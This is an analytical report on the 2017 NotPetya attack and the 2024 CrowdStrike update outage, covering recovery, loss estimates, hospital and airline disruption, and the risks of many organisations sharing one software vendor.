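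### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York and mid-afternoon in Sydney, and replaced it at 05:27. Windows machines were at risk only if they received the file between those times. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected.

A laptop that was off during those 78 minutes received the corrected file when its owner later turned it on. Servers and other machines that run day and night had no such protection, which probably concentrated the damage on computers that organisations could not easily do without. Being offline had also saved Maersk's directory in 2017, when a power cut disconnected a West African office before NotPetya could reach it.

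Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike could only publish a good version, which the sensor on each machine then had to download. But the bad version was still on the machine's disk, and CrowdStrike's driver loads early in the start-up sequence. Many machines therefore loaded the bad file and crashed again before they could connect to the internet and download the good one.

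Some machines downloaded the fix before crashing again. Microsoft told customers of its Azure cloud service to keep restarting their virtual machines (simulated computers running in its data centres). Some had needed as many as 15 restarts, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended plugging in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection starts working much sooner than Wi-Fi.

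Microsoft's crash data also show that machines crashed repeatedly, with over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines that day, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*. These figures are compatible with the estimate of 8.5 million affected machines because Microsoft collects only a sample of crash reports, and only from customers who agree to share them.

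### Repair by hand

If restarting did not work, somebody had to delete the file. Microsoft's *KB5042421* gives the steps for an ordinary PC. The user held the power button for ten seconds to turn the machine off, then restarted it in safe mode, which loads only the basic parts of Windows, without CrowdStrike's driver. The user then opened the CrowdStrike folder, deleted every file whose name began with C-00000291, and restarted normally.

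None of this is difficult for a technician, but at first somebody had to do it separately on each computer. If each repair took ten minutes, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would need almost 1,700 hours of work, not counting travel between offices. Representative Mike Ezell said people in rural Mississippi could have waited days for the right technician to arrive. Meyers recalled offering to drive ten hours to help one customer.

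Administrators could not repair cloud machines in person. Instead, they could detach a crashed machine's virtual disk, connect it to a working machine, delete the file there and put the disk back. Microsoft also suggested restoring the machine from a backup made before 04:09 UTC.

Disk encryption slowed the repair further. BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts a computer's drive to keep thieves from reading it, could require a recovery key before the machine would start in safe mode. Each computer has a different key, and many people had never needed theirs. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations could not look up their keys because the outage had made them unavailable. Maersk had faced a similar problem after NotPetya, when it could not easily restore its servers without a directory that the malware had also destroyed.

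On 20 July, CrowdStrike published an experimental method for starting computers in safe mode without the recovery key. Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested it for TechTarget, said it worked and that the drive stayed encrypted. Computers that required a PIN at start-up still needed it. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an advisory firm, concluded that companies should manage their recovery keys in advance and adapt their recovery plans to encrypted disks.

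Criminals exploited the confusion. CrowdStrike warned about a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update, both of which installed software that steals information. Customers urgently searching for repair instructions had to work out which were genuine.

Automation eventually sped up the work. Microsoft released a tool that ran the repair from a USB stick. It also had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the recovery around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). On 22 July, CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair that did not need anyone at the machine. Meyers said most of the recovery happened after this. He remembered the automated repair arriving "within the next day or so", but according to CrowdStrike's written timeline, it came three days after the crash.

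By the afternoon of 24 July, California time, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%. CrowdStrike notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery may have been almost complete by then.

The percentage appears to count all of the company's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so it would understate the share of crashed machines still offline. If half of the sensors had gone down, for instance, 97% online would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still offline. A working sensor also shows only that the computer is running, and an airline or hospital may need much longer to clear its backlog.

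### Why less than 1% of Windows machines mattered so much

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, which implies a total of more than 850 million. That total includes home computers, very few of which would run a security product built for large organisations.

CrowdStrike's share was much higher among large organisations. The company told Congress that, as of April 2024, it protected 298 of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) and 43 of the 50 states. Swalwell put its share of spending on this type of security software at 17.7%, more than any competitor's. The outage grounded flights, led hospitals to cancel surgery and disrupted emergency call centres. It also affected the Social Security Administration and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

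Not every large company that used CrowdStrike was badly hit. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were customers, but Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage had affected about a quarter of the Fortune 500. The estimate may count only serious disruption. Some customers may also have had few Windows machines running the sensor, or few that were online when the faulty update went out.

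The number of crashed machines doesn't measure the disruption, which could differ greatly between two organisations with the same count. A crashed laptop may keep one employee from working for a morning, while a crashed server can stop everyone who depends on it, including people whose own computers are fine.

The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* reports that Microsoft's Azure service had an outage on 18 July, separate from the CrowdStrike failure, that cut customers off from their virtual machines. Some accounts of the disruption may have mixed up the two events because they happened so close together.

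### Comparison with NotPetya

CrowdStrike's update reached its victims faster than NotPetya did, but the damage was much easier to undo.

| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Attackers sent it out for 3 hours 20 minutes; it spread through Maersk in about 7 minutes | CrowdStrike sent the file out for 78 minutes |
| **Reach** | More than 2,000 companies confirmed in Ukraine, plus others abroad; about 62,000 machines at Maersk alone | About 8.5 million machines worldwide |
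| **Reversibility** | Victims generally had to rebuild from backups; Maersk took two to three months to recover fully | Deleting one file repaired a machine; about 99% of sensors were online after ten days |

Unlike NotPetya, CrowdStrike's file could not spread from one computer to another, so it crashed only machines that ran the Falcon sensor. A company that used Falcon on half of its computers could expect the other half to keep working, as long as they did not depend on the crashed ones.

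Recovery times differed mostly because NotPetya destroyed data. CrowdStrike's customers still had their files and their directories, so recovery depended mainly on how quickly staff could get to each machine. NotPetya's victims needed an undamaged copy of what they had lost, and extra staff could not help if no copy existed.

An attacker who hijacked CrowdStrike's update channel might do deliberate damage, as NotPetya did, on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, asked his colleagues to imagine what a skilled hostile state could do if a routine update could cause this much disruption. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) argues that this bug would have been of limited use to such an attacker. It let the driver read the wrong memory but not change it, and CrowdStrike found no way to use it to take control of a machine. Two outside security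 firms examined these claims.

The sensor also checks that each data file comes from CrowdStrike's servers and that nobody has altered it on the way. This protects against someone who intercepts the connection, but it would do less against intruders inside the company, like the attackers who took over M.E.Doc's own server. Intruders who could publish data files might still crash machines if they found another bug of this kind. To destroy data as NotPetya did, they would probably need to get malicious code into a new version of the sensor, which CrowdStrike releases in stages. But a staged rollout reveals only faults that appear early, and the M.E.Doc backdoor had been on customers' computers for days before the attackers used it.

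## What the two failures cost and who bore the losses

No one kept a central record of the losses from NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage. The published totals come from a White House official, an insurance company, the victims and a few researchers. Some include only direct losses, meaning the lost sales and repair costs of the companies whose computers failed. Others also include estimates of what those companies' customers lost, which is harder to measure.

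### Direct losses from NotPetya

Crosignani and colleagues made the most detailed study of NotPetya's costs. They revised it in July 2021 and published a later version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023. For the 2021 revision, they searched American securities filings for mentions of the attack, went through more than 4,500 newspaper articles and checked the results against a book by the journalist Andy Greenberg. They were left with eight listed companies after excluding those in Ukraine and Russia, along with hospitals, government agencies and private firms that their other databases did not cover.

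| Company | Reported cost | Share of company's assets | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | 0.7% | Manufacturing, research and sales; Merck could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | 1.2% | Its European business, TNT Express, still relied on manual work six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | 0.4% | Volume fell by 20%; staff handled the rest by hand |
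| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | 0.3% | Global logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | 0.5% | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | 1.6% | Dictation and transcription services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | 0.6% | Email at various sites for days; some sales slipped to the next quarter |
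| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Under 0.1% | Limited |

These costs total $1.8 billion, which is probably an underestimate even for large listed companies. The French construction company Saint-Gobain is missing from the total because the researchers had no earlier data on its customers and suppliers, but an October 2020 draft by Crosignani and colleagues put its expected losses at $387 million. Some losses also kept growing, and Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, later put FedEx's at about $1 billion, up from the $300 million the company first disclosed.

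### Losses among the victims' customers

The researchers then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. These were mostly large listed firms too. The researchers estimated the attack's effect on these customers and suppliers by comparing them with similar firms that had no business with the eight. Suppose two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, and one ships its goods with Maersk while the other uses Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If the first company's profits fall by more than the second's after June 2017, the extra fall is an estimate of the damage that came through Maersk.

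Crosignani and colleagues applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to yearly accounts from 2014 to 2018, comparing firms in the same country, industry and size group. It works only if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the attack. This is plausible because a company in Ohio had no influence over whether its shipping line filed taxes in Ukraine, and the two groups' profits had followed similar trends before the attack.

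After the attack, customers' annual operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of the typical firm's profitability. Four other versions of the comparison gave drops of 1.0 to 1.5 points. But the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

Suppliers to the eight companies had no statistically significant losses. Merck's factories might be unable to make a vaccine, but a firm that sold ingredients to Merck could often still deliver them or find another buyer. The researchers also found an effect of almost exactly zero on the customers of the affected customers. The databases would not have included losses among small contractors, such as the truckers who waited outside Maersk's terminals.

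Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Those with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit saw profits fall by 2.9 percentage points as a share of assets. Those with five or more had no measurable fall, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The researchers also compared suppliers by how specialised their products were, using research spending as a rough measure. Customers of the more specialised suppliers lost about 1.7 points, while the loss for the others was small and not statistically significant. A firm with several suppliers can still lack an alternative if only one of them makes the part it needs.

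The customers mostly absorbed the losses without cutting jobs or investment. They ran down their cash and borrowed more, largely from credit lines that banks had already promised them. The banks charged them higher interest because the customers now looked riskier. This worked partly because the banks were still operating. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same researchers, warns that the outcome could have been worse if NotPetya had disabled the banks too.

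Some of the cost later fell on the companies that had been hit. Within six months, their affected customers had added 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the relevant industry than comparison firms had. In 2018, these customers were also more likely to drop the supplier whose disruption had affected them.

An attack on a technology provider for banks did spread further. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) studied the attack, which took the provider offline for several days, in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*. Banks that did not use the provider also ran short of cash, because expected payments from its customers did not arrive. Backup plans at the banks and the provider cut the effect on payments by more than half. Payments move between banks every day, so a missing one causes trouble much sooner than a late shipment of goods, which a customer may be able to cover from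 stock.

### The $7.3 billion estimate

Crosignani and colleagues convert the fall in customers' profits into a loss of $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and call this conservative. That figure is much less reliable than the finding that profits fell. Their published averages imply that the affected customers had roughly $560 billion in combined yearly operating profit and $9.1 trillion in combined assets. The $7.3 billion matches 1.3% of the profit, but the researchers measured a fall equal to 1.3% of assets, which would be about $118 billion.

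A loss of $118 billion is hard to believe for an attack that cost the eight companies $1.8 billion. The gap probably arises because the statistical comparison gives customers of every size equal weight. The largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets, and a very large company that bought a little from Mondelez or WPP is unlikely to have lost 1.3% of its assets as a result. The average doesn't show how much the largest firms lost, but their losses largely determine the total in dollars.

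The estimate has also changed between versions of the study. The October 2020 draft gave $10 billion, and MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* reported a still higher figure, presumably from another draft. The study is good evidence that customers lost money and that those with few alternatives lost the most, but weak evidence that customers lost four times as much as the direct victims. That ratio is not a sound basis for predicting the cost of other outages.

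### Where the $10 billion total comes from

The usual figure for NotPetya's total cost, more than $10 billion, is older than any of these estimates. WIRED's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018) attributed it to a White House assessment and said that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, had confirmed it. When the White House publicly blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018, it spoke only of "billions of dollars in damage", as ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* reported. The White House does not seem to have published a breakdown or a method.

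Many later publications repeat the White House's figure for NotPetya, including the New York Fed researchers' own summary, but this repetition doesn't independently support it. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 public estimates for 24 major cyberattacks since 1998 and found that popular articles often republished figures without saying where they came from. He still considers the White House's figure the most credible for NotPetya. A rival estimate of $8 billion was an off-the-cuff remark that he himself had made at an insurance workshop.

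In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer also tried to trace the losses to named victims. He attributes up to $560 million to Ukraine, about $1.7 billion to Merck, $1 billion to FedEx, $300 million to Maersk and a combined $1.3 billion to Saint-Gobain, Mondelez and several others. These add up to $4.9 billion, or about half of the White House total. He assumes that companies that never published a loss had only small losses.

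Even the $4.9 billion total includes some high estimates. The Merck figure comes from insurance data and is more than twice the $670 million the company reported for 2017. If the smaller figures Crosignani and colleagues list for Merck and FedEx are right, the traceable total is closer to $3.3 billion. The estimate for Ukraine is even less reliable. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces it to the finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, who offered 0.5% of GDP as his "boldest assumption". No record of his method survives, and Johansmeyer thinks the true loss could be as low as $200 million.

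The missing half may still be real. Large listed companies generally have to disclose serious losses, so Johansmeyer's assumption is reasonable for them, but it is much less safe for hospitals, private firms and the thousands of small businesses affected by the attack. Early counts based on disclosures were certainly too low. The security company Cybereason totaled the lost revenue in earnings reports at $592.5 million, then at $892.5 million after FedEx reported, and eventually at $1.2 billion in *NotPetya still roils company's finances, costing organizations $1.2 billion in revenue*.

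The $1.8 billion in direct losses and $7.3 billion in losses among customers total $9.1 billion, but this doesn't confirm the White House figure of $10 billion, because nobody knows whether the White House counted customers' losses, and the study leaves out Ukraine and many other victims. The evidence supports direct losses of several billion dollars. The $10 billion figure is a plausible official guess that nobody outside the government has been able to check.

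### The $5.4 billion estimate for CrowdStrike

The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage, $5.4 billion, covers only the Fortune 500. It comes from *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, so it gains if companies take outages seriously. Parametrix excluded Microsoft as a key player in the event. Using its records of past outages and service reports from about 6,000 technology businesses, it judged that the outage had disrupted 124 of the other 499 companies. It then estimated the losses with its own financial model, whose formulas it did not set out.

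The CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion, an average of $43.6 million for each disrupted company, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Health care companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion, as CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* reports. All six airlines in the Fortune 500 were disrupted, and together they lost about $860 million (Claims Journal, 2024). The companies probably bore most of these losses themselves. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the analytics firm CyberCube both estimated that insurance would cover only a small part of the damage (Gorelick, 2024).

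The estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies and public bodies. It also leaves out knock-on losses, which Parametrix says would make the overall impact higher. No study like the New York Fed's exists for CrowdStrike, so nobody has measured how much the victims' customers lost.

Parametrix's monitoring suggests that the knock-on losses may have been limited partly because relatively few technology companies were disrupted. On a normal working day, about 300 of the technology companies it follows report an interruption. On 19 July, 700 did, and a larger share than usual called the interruption critical, but some earlier cloud outages had produced more than 1,000 reports. Many technology companies run their cloud servers on Linux, which the faulty update did not affect. If those servers had failed too, many of the businesses that use these companies' services would also have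 been disrupted.

### Disrupted hospital services

A dollar estimate for health care companies reveals little about what happened in hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) could track disruptions in hospitals because they were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware. About every three hours, they checked how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded and recorded a disruption when the number fell far below its usual level. They also tested the connections that hospitals use to share health records.

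Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%, during the CrowdStrike outage. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly related to patient care, including staff access to health records, fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or could not be identified.

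Most of the disruptions the address scans found ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. Heritage Valley, by comparison, was without its cardiology and radiology systems for about a week after NotPetya.

The researchers could not establish whether any patient was harmed. A system that could not be reached from outside may still have worked inside the hospital, and staff may have had paper records to fall back on. The researchers also inferred the connection to CrowdStrike from timing alone, though the timing is persuasive. They counted 128 failures of record-sharing connections on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before. The data came largely from hospitals that use record software from one company, Epic, and the scans could miss systems behind firewalls or in the cloud. The 34% is therefore an estimate for these hospitals, not for American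 health care as a whole.

### Delta's slow recovery

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike outage. The airline cut its forecast for quarterly revenue growth from 2–4% to at most 1%, and the US Transportation Department opened an investigation, according to Air Freight News' *Delta Air cuts revenue forecast on hit from CrowdStrike outage*. Analysts thought the outage had hurt Delta far more than its rivals (Rogelberg, 2024, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*).

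Delta lost $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation in cash and frequent-flyer miles, according to its securities filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity (2024). It spent another $170 million, mostly on reimbursing passengers and on its crews, and saved $50 million in fuel on cancelled flights. The net cost was $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight. Delta was preparing to claim damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had a reason to count every loss it could. Its figure excludes the time passengers lost and any of their expenses it did not refund.

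Subtracting Delta's figure from Parametrix's estimate would leave only $360 million for the other five airlines, an average of $72 million each. This calculation may be unreliable because Parametrix published its estimate within a week of the outage, when Delta had barely stopped cancelling flights, and may have underestimated Delta's losses. Still, the comparison suggests that companies hit by the same file on the same morning could lose very different amounts, depending on how quickly they restored operations.

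### What made the outages expensive

NotPetya cost the eight companies in the New York Fed study an average of about $227 million each, roughly five times Parametrix's average for a company that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted. The comparison is rough because the researchers could only find NotPetya victims whose losses were big enough to report. But much of the difference probably comes from how long the disruptions lasted. NotPetya halted work at many of its victims for three or four weeks, while most of CrowdStrike's customers needed hours or days to recover. The CrowdStrike outage still cost billions in total because it disrupted so many large companies at once.

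The length of an outage also affects how far the losses spread. A factory can run on its stock of parts or wait for a container for a few days, but not for a month. This is another reason not to apply NotPetya's ratio of customers' losses to direct losses to the CrowdStrike outage, which most companies got through within days. Hospitals and airlines have less slack. A hospital cannot stockpile access to today's scans, and an airline that cancels a flight must rebook its passengers and get its crew to where they are needed next.

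A victim's size is a poor guide to how much its failure disrupts others. Nuance was the smallest of the eight companies, but hospitals relied on it to turn doctors' dictation into records. The effect on customers depended on whether they could switch to another supplier that was still working. After NotPetya they often could, because the attack had hit Maersk but spared Evergreen, a rival shipping line. Travellers whose flights were cancelled on the morning of the CrowdStrike outage had less choice, because the same update had disrupted all six of the Fortune 500 airlines.

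## When sharing one vendor is worse than using many

If the six airlines had each relied on a different security company, each would probably still have had a serious software failure eventually, but on different days. Using many vendors helps when a hundred failures at once do more harm than a hundred spread over many years, though it does not by itself make failures rarer.

### A hundred firms

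Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance each year of a software failure that stops its work. If each firm has its own vendor and the vendors fail independently of one another, the group suffers an average of one failure a year. If all the firms share a single vendor with the same 1% chance of failing, the average is still one a year, but the failures happen together, with all hundred firms stopping in the same year about once a century on average.

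The two cases differ in variance, which measures how far results spread around their average. The variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 with separate vendors and 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 with a shared vendor. With separate vendors, the chance that ten or more firms fail in the same year is less than one in ten million.

Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, so ten failures together do a hundred times as much harm as one. The average of a squared number is its variance plus the square of its mean. Expected harm is therefore 0.99 + 1, or about 2, with separate vendors, and 99 + 1, or 100, with the shared one. For the two to be equal, the shared vendor would have to fail about fifty times less often, or once in 5,000 years instead of once in 100.

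If harm is proportional to the number of failures, one shared vendor causes the same expected harm as many equally reliable vendors, so a shared vendor that is even slightly more reliable is the better choice. If harm grows with the number of failures to the power of 1.5, halfway between proportional and squared, the shared vendor must fail about one-seventh as often to cause no more expected harm than many vendors.

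Nobody seems to have measured how the harm from a software failure grows with the number of victims. NotPetya suggests that it may grow faster than the number of victims, because the customers who lost most had few alternative suppliers, and a failure that stops every supplier puts all customers in that position. But some costs fall when everyone has the same problem, as when Microsoft could write one repair tool for all of CrowdStrike's customers. In a hiring example from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), the total harm does not change. If a hundred people apply for ninety jobs, ten will end up without one, whether the employers rank them with one algorithm or with ninety.

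The example also assumes that a vendor's failure stops all of its customers, which was not true of CrowdStrike. If each failure stopped only half of them, and each firm's risk stayed at 1%, expected harm under the square rule would be 50 instead of 100.

A choice between one vendor and a hundred is also unrealistic. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three systems to choose from. The table shows the outcome when the hundred firms split equally among different numbers of independent vendors.

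| Vendors | Chance that at least one vendor fails in a year | Expected harm (square rule) | How many times less often a single shared vendor must fail to match this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | – |
| 2 | 2% | 50.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3% | 34 | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 2 | 50 |

When the realistic alternative is three vendors, the shared vendor needs to be only about three times as reliable as each of them, and a large company with more money for testing might manage that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage* warns that failures could be more frequent and more problematic with more vendors. The table supports the claim about frequency, but it also shows that each failure would stop fewer firms.

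### Backups that share a cause

These figures assume that vendors fail independently, an assumption that engineers in dangerous industries have learned not to rely on. They call the problem common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple component failures "from shared root causes".

Suppose a firm has a main system and a backup, and each is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's downtime comes from something that stops both, such as a bad update that both install. These shared failures take both systems down 0.1% of the time. Their separate failures, 0.9% each, also overlap by chance 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, of the time. In total, both systems are down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year,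 which is about eleven times as long as if they failed independently.

More than nine-tenths of that time comes from the shared cause, so a second backup with the same weakness would only reduce the total from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas an independent one would divide it by a hundred. This is why Maersk's roughly 150 copies of its directory protected the company so poorly from NotPetya. In the simplest method of calculating such risks, described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, engineers count only the shared causes and ignore failures that coincide by chance. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that a raised chance of common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk it finds when assessing a deficiency at a plant.

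The same correction applies to the hundred firms. If a tenth of failures come from something that all hundred vendors share, such as a flaw in a popular component, expected harm under the square rule rises from 2 to almost 12. That is slightly worse than with ten fully independent vendors, and adding more vendors cannot bring expected harm below 10.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Products from different companies can share flaws, because people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Researchers tested this in the 1980s because some engineers wanted to rely on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority answer is used when all the versions are run. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

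*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

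Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Programs from both universities failed together, so the overlap did not come from one university's teaching. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately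 make mistakes in the same places.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed the result on the students' informal methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had since reached the same result with 20 programs written by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended. They acknowledged that their own experiment was limited, since it covered one problem and its longest program had about 1,000 lines.

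Figures in the reply show that diversity reduced failures in the experiment, which is sometimes taken as proof that diversity does not work. An average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40, a reduction by a factor of about seventeen. Voting would have helped far more if the programs had failed independently. At the published rates, the groups would then have failed on about 1 input in a million.

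Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain probably came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 224 other programming problems and found that voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would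 have allowed.

A buyer cannot easily check whether two products fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to observe.

In these experiments, several programs mishandled the same difficult inputs, which suggests that two security products may well miss the same unusual attack. The results are less relevant to failures like CrowdStrike's, because a competitor's product would not have received the faulty file. Two vendors' failures are much closer to independent when the cause is a bad or hijacked update.

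### The argument over Windows

The best-known warning about software monocultures is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which argued that the dominance of Windows endangered everyone, including people who used something else. Seven security specialists wrote the report, and a trade association that had warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case published it. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing it, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

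Geer and colleagues started from how worms spread. A worm that can break into one Windows computer can break into most of the others it finds, because they run the same software. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on all of them. That requires different kinds of computers. Customers were unlikely to diversify by themselves, because their files and programs tied them to Windows and they needed to exchange documents with other Windows users. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the technical details that competitors needed. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

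They believed this limit would remove the monoculture risk. That seems too strong, because two equal vendors only halve the expected harm in the example of the hundred firms. The report also argued that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors, but this estimate was based on the amount of code, not a count of flaws. The monoculture argument doesn't depend on that claim, since it would apply even to a very well-made system if nearly everyone used it.

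Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later changed his emphasis. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the earlier analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, networks and other software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems costs more and requires more expertise, so one system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two systems provide little diversity and give attackers more ways in.

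The variety that limited Storm helped much less against the failures of 2017 and 2024, because a worm has to get past each computer's defences, whereas an update from a trusted vendor is already inside them. CrowdStrike's file crashed Windows machines with many different settings.

Using different systems protects an organisation better against a shutdown than against data theft. Suppose it runs two independent systems, each with a 1% chance of a break-in. If it can keep working as long as one of them survives, its risk of a shutdown falls to 0.01%. If both hold the same secret data, an intruder needs to break into only one, and the risk of theft rises to almost 2%. Using different systems also protects less against attackers who prepare for several of them. NotPetya already combined several attack methods, though all of them worked only on Windows.

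The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that a workshop of experts advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed that most successful attacks exploited badly chosen settings, which experts could get right once and copy everywhere. They had no data to confirm this, and they recognised that identical software would make attacks on programming flaws worse. They also warned that in a network of mixed systems, one compromised machine was more likely to let an attacker compromise the rest.

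One solution is to vary the software automatically. Windows Vista, for example, could place parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on different computers. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular address will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity "a very sensible defense". But this defense would have done little against NotPetya or the CrowdStrike failure. The attackers behind NotPetya did not need a memory flaw to install their backdoor. And because the technique works by turning break-ins into crashes, it offers no protection from an update that causes crashes, as CrowdStrike's did.

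### Why sensible purchases can leave society exposed

Each of the hundred firms can make a reasonable decision and still contribute to a bad result. Suppose the shared vendor is slightly better than the others and fails in 0.9% of years instead of 1%. Any firm that switches to it reduces its own risk by a tenth. But if all hundred switch, expected harm under the square rule rises from about 2 to 90.

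The additional harm comes from companies failing at the same time, and much of it falls on outsiders, such as passengers who cannot find another flight. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. NotPetya's effect on its victims' customers is the best evidence that such costs are real, though their total size is uncertain.

A firm might even prefer to fail at the same time as its competitors. NotPetya's victims lost customers to other suppliers, which could not have happened if every supplier had stopped operating. This gives a company another reason to buy what its competitors buy.

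Companies that make decisions with algorithms can also be worse off as a group when they all adopt the same one, even if it is the best choice for each of them alone. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) cites this 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan.

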